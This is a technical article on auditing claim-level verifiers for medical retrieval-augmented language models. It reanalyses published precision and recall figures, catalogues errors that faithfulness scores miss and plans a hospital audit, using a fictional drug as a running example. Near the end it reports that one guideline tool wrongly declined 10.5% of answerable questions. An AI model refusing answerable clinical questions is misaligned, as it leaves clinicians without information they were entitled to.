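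Five errors in 100 claims does not mean that 5% of accepted claims are wrong, because the sample contains too many disputed claims. The calculation has to weight each group by its share of the 300:

1. GPT-5.4 had not refuted 289 of the 300 claims, a share of 0.963. The internist found 2 errors among 89, a rate of 0.0225.
2. GPT-5.4 had refuted 11 of the 300, a share of 0.037. The internist found 3 errors among these 11, a rate of 0.273.
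3. The weighted rate is 0.963 × 0.0225 + 0.037 × 0.273 = 0.0216 + 0.0100 = 0.032.

The estimate is therefore 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. According to the paper, pooling the groups would overstate the rate about threefold, but 5% is only about 1.6 times 3.2%.

The verifier accepted 14,274 claims in total, so the estimate implies about 452 missed errors, with an interval from 95 to 963. Combining this projection with the audit gives a rough picture of the whole verifier:

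| | Errors | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 284 | 322 |
| Accepted | 452 (projected) | 13,822 |

On these figures, recall was about 39% (284 of 736), though the confidence interval runs from 23% to 75%. This estimate doesn't depend on comparing different answers. Specificity was about 98%, so the verifier wrongly flagged only about 2% of sound claims. But because only about 5% of all claims were errors, false alarms still outnumbered correct flags.

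The weighting also makes the second judge seem less effective. GPT-5.4 refuted three of the five errors and called a fourth "unverifiable", so the paper concludes that using both models could catch most remaining errors. After weighting, however, the disputed claims contain only about a third of the missed errors, and the rest are in claims that GPT-5.4 did not refute. Sending disputed claims to a human reviewer, as the paper proposes, is efficient but would leave most of the missed errors in place.

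The same projection suggests that GPT-5.4, as the only verifier, would flag about 900 claims, of which about 380 would be real errors (42% precision, 51% recall). This estimate is very rough because it relies on three errors among 11 claims. It suggests that a stronger model would find more errors, but that the claims it flags would be no more likely to be real errors.

### How rewriting introduces errors

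After GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims, the verifier checks the new answer. This repeats until the verifier refutes nothing, up to a maximum of three times.

A false alarm can turn a correct claim into a wrong one. Suppose the belcotran answer correctly gives the half dose for an adult as 50 mg twice daily, but the search returns the children's protocol, which gives 1 mg/kg. The verifier refutes the adult dose, and GPT-5.4 replaces it with the children's dose. If the verifier is then given the same passage, it will accept the new claim.

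| What happened to the claim | True hallucinations (59) | Verifier errors (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Ended correct | 38 | 18 |
| Became narrower or weaker | 8 | 17 |
| Became wrong through rewriting | 4 | 15 |
| Stayed as it was | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last attempt | 6 | 8 |
| Differed between runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

Rewriting fixed 38 real errors but made 15 correct claims wrong. It weakened others until the verifier no longer flagged them. It also weakened 11 of the 18 cross-source claims this way, which were medically correct but lacked support in the guideline text. Weakening a correct claim is safer than making it wrong, but it gives the clinician less information.

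The loop ended with no refuted claims in 85.2% to 95.1% of cases, depending on the set-up. This doesn't mean that the answers were correct, because the verifier may have accepted an error. In the answers that still contained refuted claims, the researchers counted 76 such claims, of which 27 had been correct to begin with. The other 49 were genuine errors:

- 26 were original hallucinations that rewriting had not fixed.
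- 17 came from the rewriting itself.
- 3 were version mismatches.
- 3 were other new errors.

Rewriting therefore caused 35% of the genuine errors in this count. The count includes version mismatches as genuine errors, but the precision figures do not.

### Testing the 1.7% figure

The paper's headline result is that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained real errors. This figure includes only claims that the verifier still refuted at the end, so it omits any errors the verifier accepted, including bad rewrites.

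The projected 452 accepted errors would change the figure greatly. The verifier accepted an average of 7.4 claims per answer, and each has a 3.2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one is

1 − 0.968^7.4 ≈ 0.21.

About one answer in five would then contain an error, more than ten times the headline figure. The confidence interval for this share runs from about 5% to 40%. The share would be lower if errors cluster in a few answers. Rewriting may also have changed some accepted claims, but most answers had no flags and needed no rewriting.

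The paper also says that the system reduced hallucinated content by roughly an order of magnitude, from 284 flagged hallucinations to 32 answers with errors, but this compares a count of claims with a count of answers. Counted as claims, the fall is from 284 to 49, a factor of about six. Adding the projected 452 missed errors to both counts makes it a fall from 736 to 501, or about a third. The system probably improved the answers, but by much less than the paper reports.

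One internist, also an author of the paper, approved the questions, confirmed the hallucinations and reviewed the accepted claims, so we don't know how often a second clinician would disagree. The second judge was the same model that had written the answers. The verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, was a small model and was old by late 2026. Answers written from memory may also contain different errors from answers written with the guideline in view. Masimov and colleagues caution against applying the numbers to other specialties without a new evaluation.

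### The oncology study

Vladika and colleagues report much higher precision for a similar system. GPT-4o carries out every step, writes each answer from seven guideline passages instead of from memory, and labels each claim either true or false. Medically trained raters checked the verdicts on four sets of questions:

| Questions | Precision | Recall | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
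| 50 on prostate cancer, used to choose the prompts | 66% | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 100% | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real cases from a tumour board | 85% | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 86% | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

The perfect precision in the second row is based on very few flags, since only seven of the 60 answers contained a claim that GPT-4o labelled false. The hallucination detection rate of up to 80% in the abstract is from another model, MedGemma 27B, on the first set. GPT-4o detected 50%, 38%, 25% and 0% of hallucinations on the four sets, and at most 2% of the claims in each set were hallucinations.

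Adding worked examples to the prompts raised recall but lowered precision. With no examples, precision was 95% and recall was 44%. With one example, precision was 71% and recall was 62%, and with four, precision was 61% and recall was 78%. The researchers chose four because they considered missed errors worse than false alarms.

The chosen prompts had a recall of only about 50% on the three other sets, similar to the recall without examples on the first set. The prompts may have fitted the questions used to choose them too closely, since recall on those questions was 78%. The paper argues that the neurology results rule out overfitting because they resemble those on the second set, but recall on both sets is far below 78%. The new questions may also have produced errors that were harder to detect.

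Part of the gap in precision between the cancer and cardiology studies probably comes from the verifiers. GPT-4o had examples written by an oncology specialist, while GPT-4.1-mini had only a short instruction. Precision also depends on the share of claims that are wrong, which was about 8% on the first cancer set. If only 3% had been wrong, the same recall and specificity would have given a precision of about 38% instead of 66%.

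The two studies agree more closely on how often rewriting makes a correct claim false. When GPT-4o wrongly flagged correct tumour board claims, rewriting made 17% of them false. In the cardiology audit, it made 15 of 75 such claims false, or 20%. The figure was 50% when Llama 3 70B ran the system on the first cancer set. Even so, the cancer study found that correction improved more answers than it worsened, especially for the tumour board cases, which the guidelines did not answer directly.

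### VeriFact and agreement with clinicians

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checked summaries of hospital stays against the patient's own records. Its system splits a summary into statements, retrieves up to 50 facts from the record for each, and has Llama 3.1 70B return one of three verdicts. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements from 100 patients' summaries, which took 1,618 hours in total. The majority label became the reference.

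For summaries written by a language model, VeriFact agreed with the reference on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of smaller claims. The preprint suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, because 92.7% is higher than the best agreement between clinicians, 88.5%. But the 88.5% is for smaller claims, on which VeriFact scored about the same. The comparison also favours VeriFact because it was scored against a majority vote, which removes some individual mistakes, while each clinician was scored against other individual clinicians.

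*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) gives a final count of 13,070 statements. Agreement in the published study was 93.2%, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*.

These high figures come mainly from supported statements. Where at least one clinician chose "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. Selecting these statements lowers agreement because it excludes unanimous votes for "supported". But a two-to-one split gives 33% agreement, since one of the three pairs agrees, so the clinicians must rarely have been unanimous. "Not supported" also covered partly supported statements, which leave more room for judgement than plain contradictions.

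VeriFact had trouble with the same verdicts. In one of its best configurations, it never labeled a sentence from a model-written summary "not addressed". On summaries written by doctors, its agreement was only about 79%, even when "not supported" and "not addressed" were combined. The doctors had used information missing from the available records, so many more of their statements lacked support.

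For claims from model-written summaries, again with the two negative verdicts combined, agreement also rose with more evidence, from 72% with five retrieved facts to 89% with 50. The cardiology verifier was given only five passages. A passage holds more than a single fact, but some of the verifier's false alarms may still have occurred because it received too little of the guideline.

### Why correlation fell as the answers improved

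*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions from a surgical patient's point of view. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the faithfulness of each whole answer from 1 to 5, and one clinical expert rated the same answers. Faithfulness meant agreement with a reference answer, not with the retrieved passages.

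| System | Correlation between judge and expert | Standard deviation of the expert's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0.901 | 1.64 |
| With extra training (fine-tuning) | 0.882 | 1.10 |
| With retrieval | 0.821 | 0.94 |
| With both | 0.734 | 0.69 |

The researchers suggest that the judge is less reliable on more complex or nuanced answers. A simpler explanation is that the better systems got similar scores on most questions. When nearly every answer gets a 4 or 5, small disagreements lower the correlation more.

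A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. If the judge's score is the expert's score plus random noise, then

correlation = σ / √(σ² + n²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the expert's scores and n is that of the noise. For Gemini alone, a correlation of 0.901 implies that n is about 0.79. With the same noise, reducing σ to 0.69 would lower the correlation to about 0.66. The observed 0.734 is higher, so the fall is not evidence that the judge got worse. The study used rank correlation, to which this formula applies only loosely.

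The review *Artificial Authority* describes a similarly good result for whole documents. A judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini rated summaries of patient records on nine qualities, and its ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. It took 22 seconds per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes. A judge that ranks documents well can still miss an individual error, such as a wrong dose.

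### Comparing the results

The studies seem to disagree about whether automatic checking is reliable, but they measured different things:

| Study | Text used as the reference | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masimov and colleagues | Cardiology guidelines | Flagged claims | Precision of 45% to 51% |
| Vladika and colleagues | Cancer and neurology guidelines | All claims | Precision of 66% to 100%, recall of 46% to 78% |
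| Chung and colleagues | Patient records | All statements | Agreement of 89% to 93% on model-written summaries |
| Prabha and colleagues | Reference answers | Whole answers | Correlation of 0.73 to 0.90 |

Precision is calculated only from the flagged claims, while agreement also counts the supported claims that the verifier accepts. The verifier in the opening example gives the right verdict on 24 unsupported and 921.5 supported claims, so its agreement with the truth is 94.6%, although two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. A verifier that accepted all 1,000 claims would catch no errors, but its agreement would be higher, at 97%.

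## Errors that a high faithfulness score does not show

Even a verifier that made no mistakes would give high faithfulness scores to some dangerous answers, such as those that leave out a warning, repeat an error in the retrieved text, or give advice that doesn't apply to the patient. Catching these errors takes separate checks, most of which need information that a faithfulness audit doesn't use, such as a list of required points or the patient's record.

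### Evidence about the wrong drug or disease

Suppose a clinician asks about belcotran, and the search also returns a passage from the protocol for mirdaxol, another fictional drug: "Halve the dose in patients over 80." The passage doesn't name mirdaxol, which appears only in the document's heading. If the answer says to halve the dose of belcotran in patients over 80, the passage appears to support the claim.

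In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) study answers that present evidence about one drug as if it concerned the drug in the question. Such an answer can pass checks for faithfulness, hallucination and citations, because every claim comes from a real document. Under the hardest conditions of a controlled test, 13 models made this error at rates from 8% to 87%. Extra medical training did not protect against it, and models with such training had error rates of up to 86.7%.

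The researchers designed those conditions to provoke the error, so their measurement of a deployed system is a better guide to ordinary use. That system made the error for 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, probably because a search finds few documents about a new drug and fills the rest of the results with passages about older ones. When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents, the misattributions disappeared, but the models invented content instead, which a faithfulness check at least has a chance of flagging.

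Caruzzo and colleagues propose checking whether the cited evidence concerns the drug or disease in the question. Against human labels, this check had a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 98.7%. As with any verifier, the precision depends on how common the error is. If half of the answers in a test contained the error, a check that scored these figures on that test would have a precision of about 73% in the deployed system, where the error rate is 7.8%.

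The paper reports that no existing framework includes this check. An ordinary verifier should in principle catch the error anyway, because a passage about mirdaxol doesn't imply anything about belcotran. The verifier misses the error when the drug's name is missing from the passage or the claim, because chunking cut off the heading or the decomposer didn't replace "the drug" with its name. A verifier that receives the question, claims that name the drug, and the title of every document has enough information to return "not found".

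There is some evidence that a strong model can recognize when a result falls outside a claim's scope. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on medical claims accompanied by positive results that were out of scope. One claim concerned olaparib as maintenance treatment after a first round of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, but the added result came from patients who had relapsed. GPT-5.5 ignored the irrelevant result in all five runs for each of three claims. Because three claims are a small test, a hospital should add some passages about the wrong drug and check whether its own verifier rejects them.

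Adding a title to each passage uses only a few more tokens. A separate check also needs each passage to be labeled with its drug and disease, and a list that matches brand names to generic names.

### Omissions

Claim 5 is the warning not to give belcotran below a clearance of 15 mL/min. If we delete it from the original answer, the verdicts on the other seven claims stay the same, and the score falls slightly, from 6/8 to 5/7, only because the answer has one fewer supported claim. Deleting the advice to measure clearance before the first dose would lower the score by the same amount.

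If an answer has no errors, leaving out a contraindication doesn't change its score. With the wrong threshold corrected and the advice about food removed, the belcotran answer scores 7/7 with the contraindication and 6/6 without it. The patient in the question has a clearance of 20 mL/min, which could soon fall below 15, so the clinician needs that warning.

Most of the severe errors in language models' medical recommendations may be omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tests medical recommendations on 100 consultation cases and 1,000 variants of them. Physicians judged whether each possible action would help or harm the patient, and the benchmark counts harm from missing actions as well as wrong ones. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarises the benchmark's results for 20 language models and four retrieval-based clinical tools. Recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases,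 and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

The usual remedy is to measure completeness, the share of required points that the answer states, as Kim and colleagues did with their lists of must-have statements. The result depends heavily on the list. The pharmacist's reference answer for belcotran has four claims, none of which mentions the contraindication, so the answer scores 4/4 whether or not it warns of the contraindication. If the pharmacist adds the warning as a fifth point, the answer without it scores 4/5. That score may still look acceptable, so the pharmacist should also mark the points that an answer must include to pass.

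Writing such lists takes a lot of work. *First, do NOHARM* needed 12,747 annotations from 29 physicians, or about 127 for each original case. A hospital can reduce this work by writing requirements for each recommendation instead of each question. The rule "any answer that gives a dose of belcotran must also say when not to give it" would cover hundreds of questions.

A language model can also look for omissions without a list. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives a model only the question and the answer, and instructs it to find even the smallest omission that could cause a very low level of harm, then rate the harm and its own confidence. This takes one model call per answer, but it is likely to produce false alarms because nearly every short answer leaves out something of slight value. The model also compares the answer with the medical literature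 it learned in training, which may differ from the hospital's protocol. For an audit, it would be better to give the model the whole protocol and ask which lines apply to the patient but are missing from the answer.

Grading omissions helps reviewers decide which to read first. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions from 0 to 4. In one scenario about reducing harm from risky behaviour, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five responses, while Anthropic's Opus model averaged 0. Two models can therefore leave out very different things when they answer the same question, so a hospital that changes its model has to repeat the check.

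### Accurate answers that mislead

An answer can also mislead through its choice of facts. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, give the example of a search for "should i get double mastectomy". The answer cited a source for the statement that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to keep the cancer from returning. The source did say this, but it also made clear that removing both breasts has no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. A verifier would mark the statement as supported, even though a patient could easily conclude from it that the operation would protect her.

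The researchers ran 178 queries through Google's AI Overview and Perplexity. Some were about 13 diagnoses that most of the medical literature regards as controversial, and others were about 28 medical procedures. The researchers used GPT-4o to label what the answers mentioned, then spot-checked its labels.

| Query | What the answer mentions | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name of a disputed diagnosis | That it is disputed | 100% | 100% |
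| The symptoms of a disputed diagnosis | That it is disputed | 56% | 69% |
| The complications of a procedure | Statistics on how rare they are | 4% | 5% |
| The complications of a procedure | The procedure's benefits | 6% | 10% |

Asking about a condition's symptoms presupposes that the condition exists, and the systems often answered as if it did. The wording of a question also affected the search. When the researchers asked why a procedure was safe and then why it was dangerous, on average only 16% of the pages cited in either Google answer appeared in both (a Jaccard similarity of 0.16). For Perplexity, the average was 31%. A verifier given only the pages retrieved for one wording may therefore have no text that would reveal the bias.

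Both products have changed since the study, so the percentages are probably out of date. The faithfulness formula still has the same weakness, because it scores each statement separately.

A reviewer can write down what a reader would conclude from the answer and verify that as an extra claim. In the mastectomy case, it would be "a double mastectomy makes the cancer less likely to return", which the source contradicts for most patients. Writing these conclusions takes a careful reader several minutes per answer, and two readers may draw different conclusions, so this check suits a small sample. An easier test is to ask the same question with opposite wording. "Why is belcotran safe in kidney disease?" and "Why is belcotran dangerous in kidney disease?" should both produce the warning about a clearance below 15 mL/min. This doubles the number of answers to generate but doesn't require a reference.

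Wong and colleagues consider the objection that people should get exactly what they ask for, since a patient who asks about complications may already know the benefits. They reply that people tend to search for what they already believe, and that good health literacy doesn't fully prevent this. The objection is stronger for clinicians, who know more of the background and have less time, so it seems reasonable to require a clinical tool to include only the context that could change what the clinician does.

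### Superseded and conflicting sources

The wrong threshold in claim 4 of the belcotran answer might have come from an old document. If version 1 of the protocol allowed the full dose from a clearance of 25 mL/min, and someone forgot to remove it from the index, the search could return both versions. A verifier that looks for one supporting passage would then accept claim 4, and faithfulness would rise from 6/8 to 7/8 because the context contains an outdated rule. The reverse happened in the cardiology audit's version mismatches, where the verifier flagged claims that followed a different version of the guideline.

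This check is mostly record-keeping to make sure that superseded documents are removed from the index on the day the new version takes effect. It takes little work per document, but someone has to be responsible for it.

Two current documents, such as a hospital protocol and a national guideline, can also disagree, and removing old versions doesn't fix that. *eTracer* (2026) points out that methods that look only for support can't distinguish a claim that no source mentions from one that a source contradicts. Vector search can make this worse by favouring passages that agree with a claim and missing those that refute it, which Sahoo and colleagues call an "entailment trap". For example, it might rank a study that links a biomarker to a disease above one that found no association after adjusting for other causes.

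One task at the TREC 2025 evaluation required systems to find both supporting and contradicting articles for each sentence. An audit can do the same by running a second search for passages that conflict with each claim. This roughly doubles the amount of searching and judging, and will produce some false alarms.

Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *When Evidence Contradicts*, tried to measure how much conflicting sources harm the answers. They took patient information on 1,476 medicines from Australia's drug regulator, turned its six standard headings into questions, and retrieved PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. They scored contradictions in three steps:

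1. Pair up similar sentences from two abstracts.
2. Have an NLI model estimate the probability that each pair conflicts, and keep the highest value.
3. Average these values for each abstract over all the others retrieved for the same question.

Five small or older models then answered from five abstracts, chosen in one of three ways. The researchers measured how many words each answer shared with the regulator's text, using a score called ROUGE-1. They report that it fell by an average of 18.2% when the models received the most contradictory abstracts. The scores they print for the five models give a smaller fall, of about 13%:

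| Abstracts given to the models | Average ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Best match for the question, with a preference for recent work | 0.131 |
| Least contradictory | 0.118 |
| Most contradictory | 0.114 |

About three-quarters of the fall also occurred with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of it probably comes from using less relevant or older text. Word overlap is a poor measure of clinical correctness. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much contradictions matter.

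The method could still be useful for finding conflicts before anyone asks a question. A hospital could run it once over its whole index and give a pharmacist the highest-scoring pairs. An index of 1,000 passages has 499,500 possible pairs, but comparing vectors is fast. Only similar sentences need to go to the NLI model. Many of the pairs the pharmacist receives would likely be harmless, such as an adult dose and a child's dose of the same drug.

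### One trial counted twice

Researchers often publish several papers from one clinical trial. If a system retrieves two of them, it may describe a finding as confirmed by two studies. The finding itself is supported, so a verifier may pass the whole statement even though both papers report on the same patients.

Krishna and colleagues tested this with claims such as "erenumab reduces migraine frequency versus placebo in adults with episodic migraine". The first piece of evidence was the main report of the STRIVE trial. The other two available papers were a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

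When asked directly which paper was independent, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten runs for each of three claims. But when the researchers asked it in a separate prompt to weigh the evidence, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all five runs for each claim. It had the papers' titles and available identifiers, and it handled exact repeats of a passage correctly. A verifier can therefore have the right information, and be able to interpret it, without using it in a verdict.

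The researchers then labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine evidence by trial. On two new claims, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four runs in five to none, and it still counted independent trials as separate evidence. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error in every run even with the labels. The researchers picked the claims by hand, so we can't tell from these results how common the error is in practice.

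The check requires one registration number per paper, plus some reading for older trials that have none. It matters most for systems that search research papers as well as guidelines. Under the ESC's scheme, for example, counting one trial twice could raise the level of evidence from B to A. A system that holds only protocols is less exposed, but it could still count a NICE guideline and a hospital protocol copied from it as two independent sources.

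### Support without use

The model may have written a claim from memory even if the retrieved passage supports it. In that case, it may keep giving the old dose after the protocol changes.

RAG-X, the framework that Sivakumar and colleagues used to locate faults on 59 guideline questions, comes close to measuring how often this happens. Its two tests, one of the search and one of adherence to the passages, sort the responses into four groups:

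| | Adherence of 0.7 or more | Adherence below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Search found the answer** | Effective use: 29 | Information blindness: 5 |
| **Search missed the answer** | Hallucination, or "lucky guess": 20 | Correct rejection: 5 |

The two tests can't establish everything that the names "correct rejection" and "effective use" imply. A "correct rejection" need not be a refusal, because a response that ignored the passages and invented a dose would also be counted as one. Nor does "effective use" establish that the model used the passage. The same model answered about a third of the questions correctly without any passages, so some of the 29 responses may have come from memory.

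RAG-X is more informative about correct answers that lack support. The system answered 42 questions correctly, but the search found the answer to only 34. By that count, at least eight correct answers had no matching passage, though the search test may have missed a few matches. The average adherence score was still 0.84.

Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, compare each model with itself. They run the same prompt twice, changing only the evidence, and measure how much of the model's hallucination the evidence removes:

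HDI = (h₀ − h₁) / h₀,

where h₀ is the hallucination rate without the evidence and h₁ is the rate with it. Suppose two models both have 13% unsupported claims when they see the evidence. If the first has 65% without it, its HDI is 0.80. If the second has 20% without it, its HDI is 0.35. Both have a faithfulness of 0.87, but the first depends much more on the evidence.

The researchers tested four models on 119 lung cancer cases. When the models had the evidence, their support scores ranged only from 81.9% to 93.2%, while HDI ranged from 0.336 to 0.984. A low HDI can have two causes, so the researchers also measured how similar each model's outputs were with and without the evidence. If the outputs are similar, the model is probably repeating what it would have written anyway. If they differ, the model may have declined to answer without evidence, which leaves few hallucinations to remove.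 GPT-5.4-mini had a low HDI for the second, harmless reason, with only 3.2% overlap between its outputs.

HDI is a poor way to rank models by safety. The paper reports that HDI ranks Gemini 3 Flash above Gemini 2.5 Flash, while ordinary scores favour Gemini 2.5 Flash (93.2% supported, compared with 81.9%). Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better without evidence, producing unsupported claims in 64.8% of cases, compared with 91.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. A model can get a high HDI by being very unreliable without evidence, so auditors should report h₀ and h₁ as well as the ratio.

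A hospital can test more directly whether answers come from the protocol by changing the half dose of belcotran from 50 mg to 40 mg in a test copy and asking the usual questions. If the answer still gives 50 mg, it came from memory, and the ordinary verifier will mark it as contradicted. This test requires a second set of answers and an index that nobody can confuse with the live one. Real revisions allow the same test without false doses. For example, a system that holds the 2024 atrial fibrillation guideline but still gives the 48-hour limit for early cardioversion is relying on memory or on an old document.

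Relying on memory is most dangerous when the local rule differs from common practice, because the model has probably seen the common rule many times in training. It matters much less for advice that rarely changes.

### The right recommendation for the wrong patient

Suppose a clinician asks about a nine-year-old who weighs 30 kg and has a creatinine clearance of 20 mL/min. The system retrieves the adult protocol and answers: "For a creatinine clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min, the dose of belcotran is 50 mg twice daily." The protocol contains this recommendation almost word for word, so the faithfulness score is 1.0. But the recommendation applies only to adults, and the children's protocol gives 1 mg/kg, so the child would get 50 mg instead of 30 mg.

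The formula misses the error because the claim doesn't mention the patient. The simplest fix is to add a claim that does: "A nine-year-old with a creatinine clearance of 20 mL/min should take 50 mg of belcotran twice daily." A verifier given the protocol's heading should then return "not found". This adds one verdict per answer and requires giving the decomposer the clinician's question.

Recommendations with many conditions need a fuller check that compares each criterion with the patient's record and marks it "met", "not met" or "unknown". The half dose of belcotran requires the patient to be an adult (not met) and to have a clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min (met). One unmet criterion rules out the recommendation.

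Systems that match patients to clinical trials already work in a similar way, because every trial has a list of eligibility criteria. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents one called VERDICT, whose explanations are meant to trace each point to the patient's chart or to a stated assumption about missing data. A clinician compared its explanations blind with those of two rival systems, using 16 patient-trial pairs for each comparison. The clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations 13 times against one rival, with three ties, and 11 times against the other, with two ties and three losses. These comparisons measured how useful the explanations were, so they don't show how often such a system would catch an inapplicable recommendation.

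A model can be given the right passage and still apply it incorrectly. *CARE-RAG* tested models with clinician-vetted questions about guidelines for Written Exposure Therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress. The models made errors even when the prompt included the authoritative passages.

The main difficulty with an applicability check is that it needs access to the patient's record, which requires privacy safeguards. Without the record, the system has only what the clinician typed, which may be a single line. Many criteria will then be "unknown", and the safest response is often to ask the clinician for the missing fact before stating a dose.

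## Planning an audit before and during clinical use

Most published evaluations of medical RAG systems do not check whether the retrieved text supports the answers. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 health-care studies from January 2024 to May 2026:

| What the study did | Studies | Share |
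|---|---|---|
| Tested the system only offline, away from clinical work | 140 | 89.2% |
| Evaluated retrieval separately | 47 | 29.9% |
| Evaluated grounding or faithfulness | 41 | 26.1% |
| Checked the evidence for single claims, sentences or citations | 22 | 14.0% |
| Tested how the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 | 5.7% |

People rated the answers in 94 studies, but only 26 of these reported how well the raters agreed. Of the 41 studies that used a language model as a judge, only 15 reported any safeguard against the judge's biases.

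Evidence from patient care is rarer still. Only two of the 157 studies were prospective clinical studies and three covered systems in real-world use, and these totals include systems that search sources other than guidelines. The word "prospective" can also mislead, since Vollmer and colleagues use it for an oral cancer benchmark that involved no patient care. Trials of clinical language models in general are scarce. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging* cites a synthesis that screened 4,609 papers and found 19 prospective randomised controlled trials. A hospital's own audit is therefore likely to be its best evidence about its system.

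### Fixing the version, the questions and the severity classes

The audit starts with a list of every document in the index, with its version and date. Nobody should change the index until the audit ends. The hospital also writes down who will use the system and for which questions. Real questions, such as those wards already send to the pharmacy, are better test questions than ones written from the protocol. Some test questions should have no answer in the protocol, and some should concern patients it doesn't cover, such as a child when the protocol is for adults.

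Clinicians then define severity classes, before they see any answers. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, ran a workshop on hallucinations in 2025. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes a test with two classes, in which a hallucination is major if it could affect a clinical decision and minor otherwise. Two classes put a double dose together with a slightly late blood test, so three may work better for protocols:

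| Class | Definition | Belcotran example |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Acting on the error could cause serious harm. | The full dose for a clearance of 27 mL/min |
| Moderate | The error could worsen care, but staff would probably notice in time. | Measuring clearance every 4 months instead of every 3 |
| Minor | The error is unlikely to affect the patient. | Unsupported advice to take the drug with food |

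The same classes should cover omissions and wrongful refusals. Workshop participants pointed out that existing risk frameworks leave out how easily a user can spot a hallucination. The error in the first example is hard to spot because a threshold of 25 mL/min looks as plausible as one of 30. A few clinicians can test the definitions by separately classifying the same 30 invented errors. They can then rewrite any definition that led to disagreement.

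### Sampling answers and reviewing claims

The auditor draws a random sample of the questions, has the system answer them, and runs the verifier on every claim in the answers. A second, targeted sample can cover rare but dangerous cases, such as questions about children or recently revised doses. The auditor needs to report the targeted sample's results separately, because combining them with the random sample's results would distort the error rate.

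Clinicians review the flagged claims and a random sample of the accepted ones, in mixed order and without seeing the verifier's verdicts. Reviewing only the flagged claims would leave the verifier's recall unknown. If a second judge disputes some accepted claims, the auditor can sample these more heavily and weight the results accordingly, as in the cardiology audit.

Reviewers need the whole protocol as well as the retrieved passages, because they must judge both whether the passages support the claim and whether the claim is right for the patient. Two clinicians should judge each claim independently, with a third to settle disagreements. If double review of every claim isn't feasible, the auditor can have two clinicians review a random subset of the sample and still report agreement between them.

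Another person can repeat a judgement only if the record contains everything the first reviewer saw. For claim 4 of the belcotran answer, it might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and patient details, as typed | Belcotran dose for an adult with a clearance of 20 mL/min |
| Full answer, and the sentence containing the claim | Sentence 2 of 4 |
| Exact claim given to the verifier | "The full dose of belcotran is for adults with a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min or more." |
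| Full text of the retrieved passages, in order | The whole protocol |
| Source document and version | Belcotran protocol, version 2, 1 March 2026 |
| Versions, prompts and settings of the answering model, decomposer, search and verifier | A saved configuration file |
| Verifier's verdict and probability | Contradicted, 0.91 |
| Clinicians' verdict, with the words that decided it | Contradicted: "30 mL/min or more: give the full dose" |
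| Severity, with a reason | Severe: a patient with a clearance of 27 would get a double dose |
| Reviewers, date and any disagreement | Two pharmacists, 12 May 2026, none |

The record should hold the text itself, because a link may later open a newer version. It should also include the search settings. Zhao and colleagues warn that two systems with the same written description can behave differently because of unreported differences in their documents or indexing.

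### How many claims to review

Suppose that clinicians review 300 independent claims and find no severe error. The true rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a sample of n claims would contain no errors only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

With no severe errors among n = 300 claims, the upper bound p on the severe-error rate is 0.0099, or about 1%, and 3/n is a good approximation. Showing a rate below 0.5% takes about 600 claims without a severe error, and a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. One severe error among 300 claims raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

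In tests described in the MHRA workshop report, SmartGuideline, a tool that answers from NICE guidance and related sources, produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, while GPT-4o without the tool produced six in 80. If the tests were independent, the upper bound on SmartGuideline's rate of major hallucinations is 0.9% of answers. If they included repeats of the same questions, the bound is higher. SmartGuideline also declined to answer in 35 tests (10.5%) although it had the relevant information. An audit that counted only hallucinations would have missed this, so wrongful refusals need their own limit.

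Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, which makes each extra claim from an answer less informative. The design effect measures this loss:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

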